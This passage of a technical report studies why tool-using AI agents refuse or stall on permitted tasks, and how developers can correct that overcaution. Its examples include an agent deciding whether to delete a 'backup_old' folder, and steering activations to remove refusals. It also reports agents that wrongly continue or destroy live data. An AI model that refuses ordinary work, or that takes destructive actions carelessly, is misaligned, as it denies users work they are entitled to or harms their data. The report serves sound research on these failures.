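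Reliance on warning words would explain both halves of DeepSeek's result, including its failure to stop when those words were missing. But the experiment used only seven pairs of tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. In a second setting, where agents wrote and published documents, the gap disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. The experiment shows that wording can matter a great deal in some tasks, but not that agents generally respond to warning words instead of facts.

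### Caution added by a prompt

Developers can make an agent overcautious without training it. Xiao also planted false warnings in documents or notes that agents would read during 51 legitimate tasks. The official records contained no reason to stop. Some agents had only their ordinary instructions, while others were also told to put caution first.

| | Stopped by the false warning, ordinary instructions | Stopped by the false warning, caution first | Task completed without a warning, ordinary instructions | Task completed without a warning, caution first |
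|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

Gemini's results look like a uniform shift in the odds of danger. It still treated tasks without a warning as safe, but doubtful evidence that it had previously dismissed now stopped it. GPT-5.4 also finished fewer of the tasks that had no warning, so the instruction made it worse at clear cases too. Since no training took place, a developer who sees this pattern in a finished product should check its instructions before blaming the training mix.

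*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from giving agents a refusal tool and a prompt that invited them to reason about safety. Without these additions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm or their harmless counterparts. With them, the models refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones.

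They also trained four open models on the same collection of about 2,000 safety tasks, with the same reward and settings. Needless refusals fell from 43% to 19% for Phi-4, but rose from 13% to 23% for Qwen3-4B and by 2 and 5 percentage points for the other two models. Because the changes went in opposite directions, the effect of the mix must depend on how the model behaved before this training. The format of the agent's reasoning also mattered. After training, one of the models refused 15% of harmless tasks and 87% of harmful ones with a separate block for thinking about safety, compared with 7% and 59% without it.

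### Do current agents refuse too much?

Most agents hold back too little on tasks that don't look harmful. AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that includes the cancelled flight, has 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair changes a single detail of the first to give the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing parameter, conflicting records or a failed tool. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

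Across 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly in 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% and was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, scoring 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for holding back.

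When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly continued had already seen it in a tool's output. Agents also refused about equally often whether a task would change something (63.0%) or only required a report (62.0%). They therefore don't seem to have learned a general penalty for irreversible mistakes, since such a penalty should make them refuse more often when their actions have consequences.

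These results are compatible with the evidence of overcaution because the tasks are different. Most of the reasons to stop in AgentAbstain are ordinary problems with a job, while Yang and colleagues' permitted tasks resemble crimes or abuse. Agents appear to be wary of things that resemble the harmful requests in their safety training and careless about many others. A developer who responds to needless refusals by making the agent bolder everywhere would therefore make the careless failures worse.

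Companies report that needless refusals have risen in some newer models and fallen in others. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused needlessly more often. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among its recent models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses fewer harmless ones, and is much less likely to take destructive actions, such as ones that cause data loss.

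Sonnet 5's results in those tests are consistent with a general increase in its readiness to refuse. Astra's improvement on both measures suggests that it tells safe and unsafe requests apart more accurately. But successive models differ in size, data, rewards and instructions, so neither comparison is evidence about the effect of the share of hazards in training.

### An experiment that would isolate the danger rate

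None of these studies changes only the rate of danger in a tool-using agent's training and then tests the agent on evidence of different strengths. A developer could do this with folders by training every agent on the same enriched tasks, with the same live and stale folders, and using a trainer that only subtracts the group's mean. The runs would differ only in whether mix weights corrected the inflated danger rate. Comparing a 20% share with a 0.1% share directly would be less informative, because the agents would also have seen different numbers of live folders.

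It is hardest to determine whether agents are overcautious because of an inflated rate of dangerous situations or because of a lopsided reward. Suppose one run uses no importance weights and a net loss of 199 for deleting live data, while another uses full weights and a net loss of 49,700. If training rewards only asking and deleting, both runs get the same updates apart from a constant factor, so no later test could show which cause made the agents cautious.

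The agent therefore has to do something else with its estimate during training. Before acting, it could state the probability that the data are live and earn a reward for accuracy, with the same weights applied. The weights should change this estimate, while the penalty for deletion should not. Four runs would separate the causes:

| Training run | Asks about "backup_old" | States the chance of live data as |
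|---|---|---|
| Full weights, net loss of 199 | No | 0.2% |
| No weights, net loss of 199 | Yes | 33% |
| Full weights, net loss of 49,700 | Yes | 0.2% |
| Full weights, net loss of 199, a sandbox log in every live folder but only 2% of stale ones | Only if it contains the log | 9% with the log, 0% without |

The test should use new folders with signs of many strengths, where a sign's strength is how many times as likely it is on live folders as on stale ones. Based on the thresholds for the two mixes, an agent trained with full weights should start asking at a strength of about 5, and one trained without weights at about 0.02. An agent trained with partial weights, chosen so that live folders count at 25 times their natural odds, should start asking at 0.2. If the switching point moves in this way, and the agent's stated log-odds shift by the same amount for every sign, an inflated danger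 rate is the cause. A general habit of asking would instead make the agent ask more often even about folders with the owner's note.

The starting model also matters, because one that almost never refuses may hardly respond to a large change in the mix, as Zhang and colleagues' agents that began with examples show. The agent should therefore already ask about some folders and delete others before training begins. Each run also needs several repeats. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same model six times with identical settings, its refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. Two runs could therefore differ by 19 percentage points by chance, which is more than most of the training effects reported so far.

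## Correcting the learned danger rate

A developer may find out only after training that an agent treats one in three "backup_old" folders as live. Mix weights could have prevented this, but repeating a long training run is expensive. The developer can instead correct the agent's probabilities, tell it the true rate, train it a little longer on ordinary tasks, or alter its internal activity while it works. If the agent is still in training, the developer can also use SAMPLR, which keeps the extra hazards but scores each decision as if danger occurred at its natural rate.

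### Dividing the odds of danger

Enrichment multiplies the odds of live data by k, so dividing by k restores the real odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) describe this correction for classifiers in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Researchers often train medical classifiers, for example, on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so the classifiers overstate the chance of disease in the general population. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the class's real share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For folders, this means multiplying the agent's estimated probabilities by the two mix weights, 0.005 and about 1.25, instead of applying the weights during training.

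With only two classes, it is easier to work with the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = estimated log-odds − ln k

The agent's estimate of 0.33 for "backup_old" has log-odds of about −0.7. Subtracting the logarithm of k, about 5.5, gives corrected log-odds of −6.2, a probability of 0.002. If the agent is certain about a folder's status, the correction leaves its probability at 0 or 1.

The corrected estimate can be used for every decision that depends on it, including decisions about questions, security alerts and risk reports. The developer can also change the correction for each operator without retraining. They would subtract 3.3 on company servers where 9 in 1,000 folders are live and 7.8 on hobby projects where 1 in 10,000 is, rather than 5.5 for both.

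The correction assumes that live and stale folders each look the same in training and in deployment. If every staged live folder contained a log from the sandbox, the agent would wrongly learn that such logs indicate a live folder, and subtracting 5.5 would not correct this. The correction also leaves an estimate of exactly zero unchanged, even if it is wrong.

When the real rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their algorithm starts from the training rate and uses it to correct every estimate. It then takes the average of the corrected estimates as the new rate and repeats until the rate stops changing. They tested it on a network trained with equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the algorithm estimated its share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share raised it to 94.0%.

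Live folders are a hundred times rarer than that class, so small errors are much more harmful. Suppose an agent gives 1% of stale folders a 99% chance of being live and judges all the others correctly. The algorithm would estimate the rate of live folders at nearly 1%, about nine times too high. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the true rate only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A rate counted from audited logs is therefore a safer basis for the correction.

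### Finding the rate the agent actually learned

Dividing by 250 is right only if the agent has learned the odds in its training mix. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of text. These models had no training data for the study's tasks, so there was no training rate to correct from. The study instead used each model's average prediction on sample data as its implicit starting rate, which could be far from the actual rate. For sentences about finance, the commercial model Jev had an implicit rate of 41% neutral, when the actual share was about 60%.

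Correcting from the implicit rate helped a little. When the proportions of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts changed, the correction reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy from 27.1 to 25.4 percentage points. Recalibrating on labelled examples before correcting reduced the gap to 7.1 points. When the researchers started from the true proportions instead of the implicit ones, the correction made results worse on both the finance and the hate-speech data.

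A developer can run the same check on folders. If the agent has learned the enriched mix, its estimates for new folders from that mix should average 0.2. If they average 0.05 instead, the agent overstates the odds of danger by a factor of only about 53, and dividing by 250 would make them nearly five times too low. A folder with a real 1% chance of being live would appear to have a 0.2% chance, and the agent would wrongly delete it. A correct average doesn't guarantee that each estimate is right, so the developer still needs some labelled folders of each kind.

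Getting an estimate of danger from an agent that only asks or deletes is harder. An ideal agent asks about a folder both when the chance of live data is 1% and when it is 90%, so its questions don't show which of these it believes. How often it asks doesn't measure danger either, because training pushes that frequency towards 0 or 1.

A model's choices can depart far from its chances of success. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was low, the model still answered most of the problems it should have declined, judging by its earlier success rate. When the penalty was very high, it declined even problems it had solved in every earlier attempt. Subtracting a constant could not recover the model's chances of success from those choices.

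The agent therefore has to state a probability before it acts, and the developer has to train it to do so accurately. Ordinary code can then apply the correction and choose between asking and deleting. If the agent made the choice itself, it might ignore the corrected number and act out of habit.

### Stating the true rate in the prompt

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent that only one folder in a thousand holds live data. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock tested how far stated base rates move a model's judgment. One prompt said that AI had written 20% of the texts in a study, another said 80%, and the model judged who had written each text. An ideal observer's log-odds of AI authorship would be 2.77 higher for every text under the 80% prompt than under the 20% prompt.

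Six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, moved by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 in one post-trained model when the prompt gave the human share first.

The table shows what would happen if agents started out believing that one "backup_old" folder in three is live, then responded to a stated danger rate in the same proportions.

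| Response to the stated rate | Apparent chance that "backup_old" is live | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of the ideal shift | 26% | Ask |
| 51% of the ideal shift | 3% | Ask |
| Ideal shift | 0.2% | Delete |
| 1.3 times the ideal shift | 0.04% | Delete |
| 3.9 times the ideal shift | Less than one in a billion | Delete |

The agent deletes "backup_old" only if the shift is at least 83% of the ideal. Too large a shift still gives the right choice for that folder but makes the agent careless with others. Suppose a danger sign is ten times as likely on live folders as on others, so that a folder with the sign has a 1% chance of being live. At 1.3 times the ideal shift, the agent estimates that chance at only 0.2% and deletes a folder it should ask about.

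Applying these results to danger is an inference, because the models judged authorship without using tools, had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and had not learned a known false rate beforehand. But the stated share mainly changed how readily the models answered "AI", and had much less effect on how well they told the two kinds of text apart. A correction for the danger rate should similarly change how readily a model judges a situation dangerous, by the right amount, with much less effect on how well it tells dangerous situations from safe ones.

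Training may help an agent use the stated danger rate correctly. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, agents given estimated probabilities in both training and use began to vary their choices, though their rewards rose only slightly. A developer could do the same here by varying the share of live folders between batches and including the current share in each prompt. An agent trained on only one share would have no reason to learn what the number means. In deployment, the prompt would give the real rate.

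### Ending training at natural rates

A developer can also end training with a phase in which live folders are as rare as on users' machines. Ideally, the agent would unlearn its excessive caution about "backup_old" and keep what it had learned about clear danger signs, but this phase could leave some of that caution in place or erase some of that knowledge.

The closest evidence comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), which used 144 simulated tool tasks, most of them legitimate requests that could go wrong. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete some files and free as much space as possible. Plaut trained four open models on pairs of recorded attempts, first to prefer the safer attempt in each pair and then to prefer the more helpful one. Separate models judged the agents' performance on tasks left out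 of training.

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. When the order was reversed, at most 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

This persistence helps with clear hazards, since the agent would probably still avoid deleting a folder that a program is writing to, but needless caution may persist too. The second phase made Plaut's agents only slightly more helpful. Across all the training sequences, safer agents were less helpful, even though the training data included attempts that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The second phase also rewarded helpfulness alone, whereas a phase at natural rates would still penalise the rare accidents.

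Studies of chat models report more forgetting. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) warns that a model may quickly stop behaving safely if later fine-tuning includes little or no safety data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as ordinary forgetting, which even harmless new data can cause. However, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that later training had masked reasoning models' safety mechanisms without removing them, and that some prompts could partly reactivate them. An agent that becomes careless in the last phase of training may therefore need only a short refresher.

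There is also a theoretical reason not to let hazards become too rare. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) analyses a learner that masters a situation the first time it meets it. With two training examples spread over four kinds of situation, matching the frequencies of actual use gave an expected score of 0.575, compared with 0.438 for giving each kind an equal share. With 20 examples, equal shares scored higher, at 0.997 compared with 0.976. If the learner can forget, rare situations need regular repetition.

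A last phase of 100 steps at natural rates would include about 26 live folders among 25,600 tasks. If one live folder in ten shows a recent write, the agent would see that sign only two or three times. The developer could add folders with this sign until they made up 2% of tasks, or about five per step, and keep all other folders at their natural rates. Adding them wouldn't change the odds for "backup_old", as long as the sign is visible from the start.

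A last phase with a natural mix of situations can also fail if the agent has stopped deleting ambiguous folders altogether. If every rollout in a group asks, that group produces no update. Beam became more willing to answer harmless requests after it was merged with a second model, but the merger changed far more than the danger rate, so its improvement isn't evidence that a natural last phase works.

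### Steering internal activations

A language model represents its input as lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer passes to the next. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without changing its parameters. To find a direction associated with refusal, researchers average the activations separately for requests the model refused and requests it answered, then take the difference between the two averages. Removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction makes the model refuse less.

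In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether steering corrects needless refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The harmless tasks included translating a sentence about making chlorine gas and judging the sentiment of a violent question. They tested one version of steering that removed a single direction everywhere and another that used a separate adjustment for each kind of task.

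| Share of requests refused | Before steering | One direction for all tasks | Adjusted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with sensitive content | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

With one direction for all tasks, the model refused harmless tasks more often than harmful ones. Maskey and colleagues explain that correct refusals have nearly the same direction whatever the request, while the direction of needless refusals varies by task. A single direction therefore captures the needless refusals, which the developer wants to remove, less well than the correct ones.

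Adjusting to the task removed every needless refusal but also more than half of the correct ones. Suppose an agent's questions about stale and live folders fell by the same amounts. At the natural rate, the agent would gain an average of 0.55 per folder by asking fewer needless questions and lose only 0.07 through extra deletions. Its average result would improve, but it would destroy another 350 live folders in every million. Correcting the danger rate could avoid the same questions about ambiguous folders and still protect every live folder that shows a clear sign of being live.

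Steering is also hard to calibrate. Prior correction subtracts 5.5 from the agent's log-odds because k is 250, but no formula gives the change in activations that would produce the same shift. The evidence for steering is limited to one small model, text tasks and single runs. Steering may be useful as a quick repair where the developer can test its effect, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of danger.

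### Redrawing the hidden facts during training

SAMPLR, the method that Jiang and colleagues built for their curriculum, prevents the agent from learning a false danger rate in the first place. It works as follows:

1. The trainer either draws a new task at natural rates or picks one from a store of tasks on which the agent still falls well short. It uses new tasks only to measure how much the agent could learn from them.
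2. During a stored task, before each action, the trainer calculates how probable the possible hidden facts are, given the agent's history and the natural rates.
3. It copies the current state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts there according to these probabilities.
4. It runs the agent's action in the second simulator and records the reward and the next state.
5. It updates the policy from the recorded results, then rescores the task and updates the store.

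The agent still practises in the situations the curriculum selects, but its results are redrawn so that its rewards reflect how common each hidden fact really is. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the redrawn results is also optimal under the natural rates, for every history that comes up in training.

SAMPLR was tested on a racing game with black ice, which the agent can't see and on which it can't brake or accelerate. Each track had its own rate of ice, about 6% on average. The trainer updated its estimate of this rate as the car drove. If five of the first 20 sections were icy, for example, the expected rate for the remaining sections rose to about 17%, and the trainer redrew their ice using the updated estimate. After training, the agents drove on longer Formula 1 tracks. The table shows their average rewards over ten runs.

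| Ice on the test tracks | Natural sampling, no curriculum | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum for track shape, natural ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rates | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did about as well as the best alternative at natural rates and better than every alternative on icier tracks. The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row, which might look like the effect of too much danger in training. Jiang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a driver who drives very slowly on dry roads after practising on too much ice.

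In the experiment, the uncorrected curriculum gave the agent too little ice. It favoured ice-free tracks, probably because their larger rewards made the agent's shortfalls larger there. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate overcaution, or that SAMPLR corrects it. It does show that SAMPLR's agents could practise on more ice than the others without driving worse under natural conditions. To test for overcaution, the researchers would have had to train another group on the same extra ice without redrawing it.

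The second simulator increased training time from 24 hours to 42. The increase could be greater for an agent that works with real software, because the trainer would have to copy files, databases and running programs before each tool call.

In the folder example, the hidden fact affects only the penalty for deletion, so the trainer can skip the redraw and apply the expected penalty, which is 0.4 for deleting any "backup_old" and 200 for deleting a folder with a recent write. This would also work with a trainer that divides by the group's standard deviation. Deleting would have a smaller penalty than asking in every group for "backup_old", so the division couldn't reverse the agent's choice.

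The trainer still needs the true probability of live data for each history. Jiang and colleagues could calculate it exactly for ice, and suggest learning it from examples when it can't be calculated. For folders, the trainer could fit a separate classifier to the enriched mix and then subtract 5.5 from its log-odds. But if the classifier missed a recent write, the penalty for deleting that folder would be set at 0.4, and the agent would learn to ignore recent writes too.

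### Testing clear and ambiguous cases separately

A fall in the total number of questions doesn't show that a correction worked. The agent may have stopped asking about "backup_old", or it may have become careless with everything. Live folders are so rare that the total would be almost the same in either case. If the share of live folders the agent asks about fell by 45 percentage points, its overall rate of questions would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

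The developer therefore needs separate test folders for each strength of evidence. The third column of the table is for folders with a sign that is ten times as likely on live data.

| After the correction | Owner's note | "backup_old" | Tenfold danger sign | Recent write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half the ideal shift | Delete | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Ideal shift | Delete | Delete | Ask | Ask |
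| 1.3 times the ideal shift | Delete | Delete | Delete | Ask |
| General loss of caution | Delete | Delete | Delete | Sometimes delete |

The two middle columns show whether the size of the correction is right. Testing only "backup_old" and the two clear signs would miss an agent that had moved slightly too far.

Maskey and colleagues divide the fall in needless refusals by the fall in correct ones, which gives 0.67 for steering with one direction and 1.57 for steering adjusted to the task. The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but it can be above 1 even when the loss of correct refusals is serious. With task-adjusted steering, they fell from 65% to 30%. A developer should also limit how many clear hazards the agent may get wrong. If the agent asks about all of 300 independently built folders with a recent write, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate for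 such folders. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 folders.
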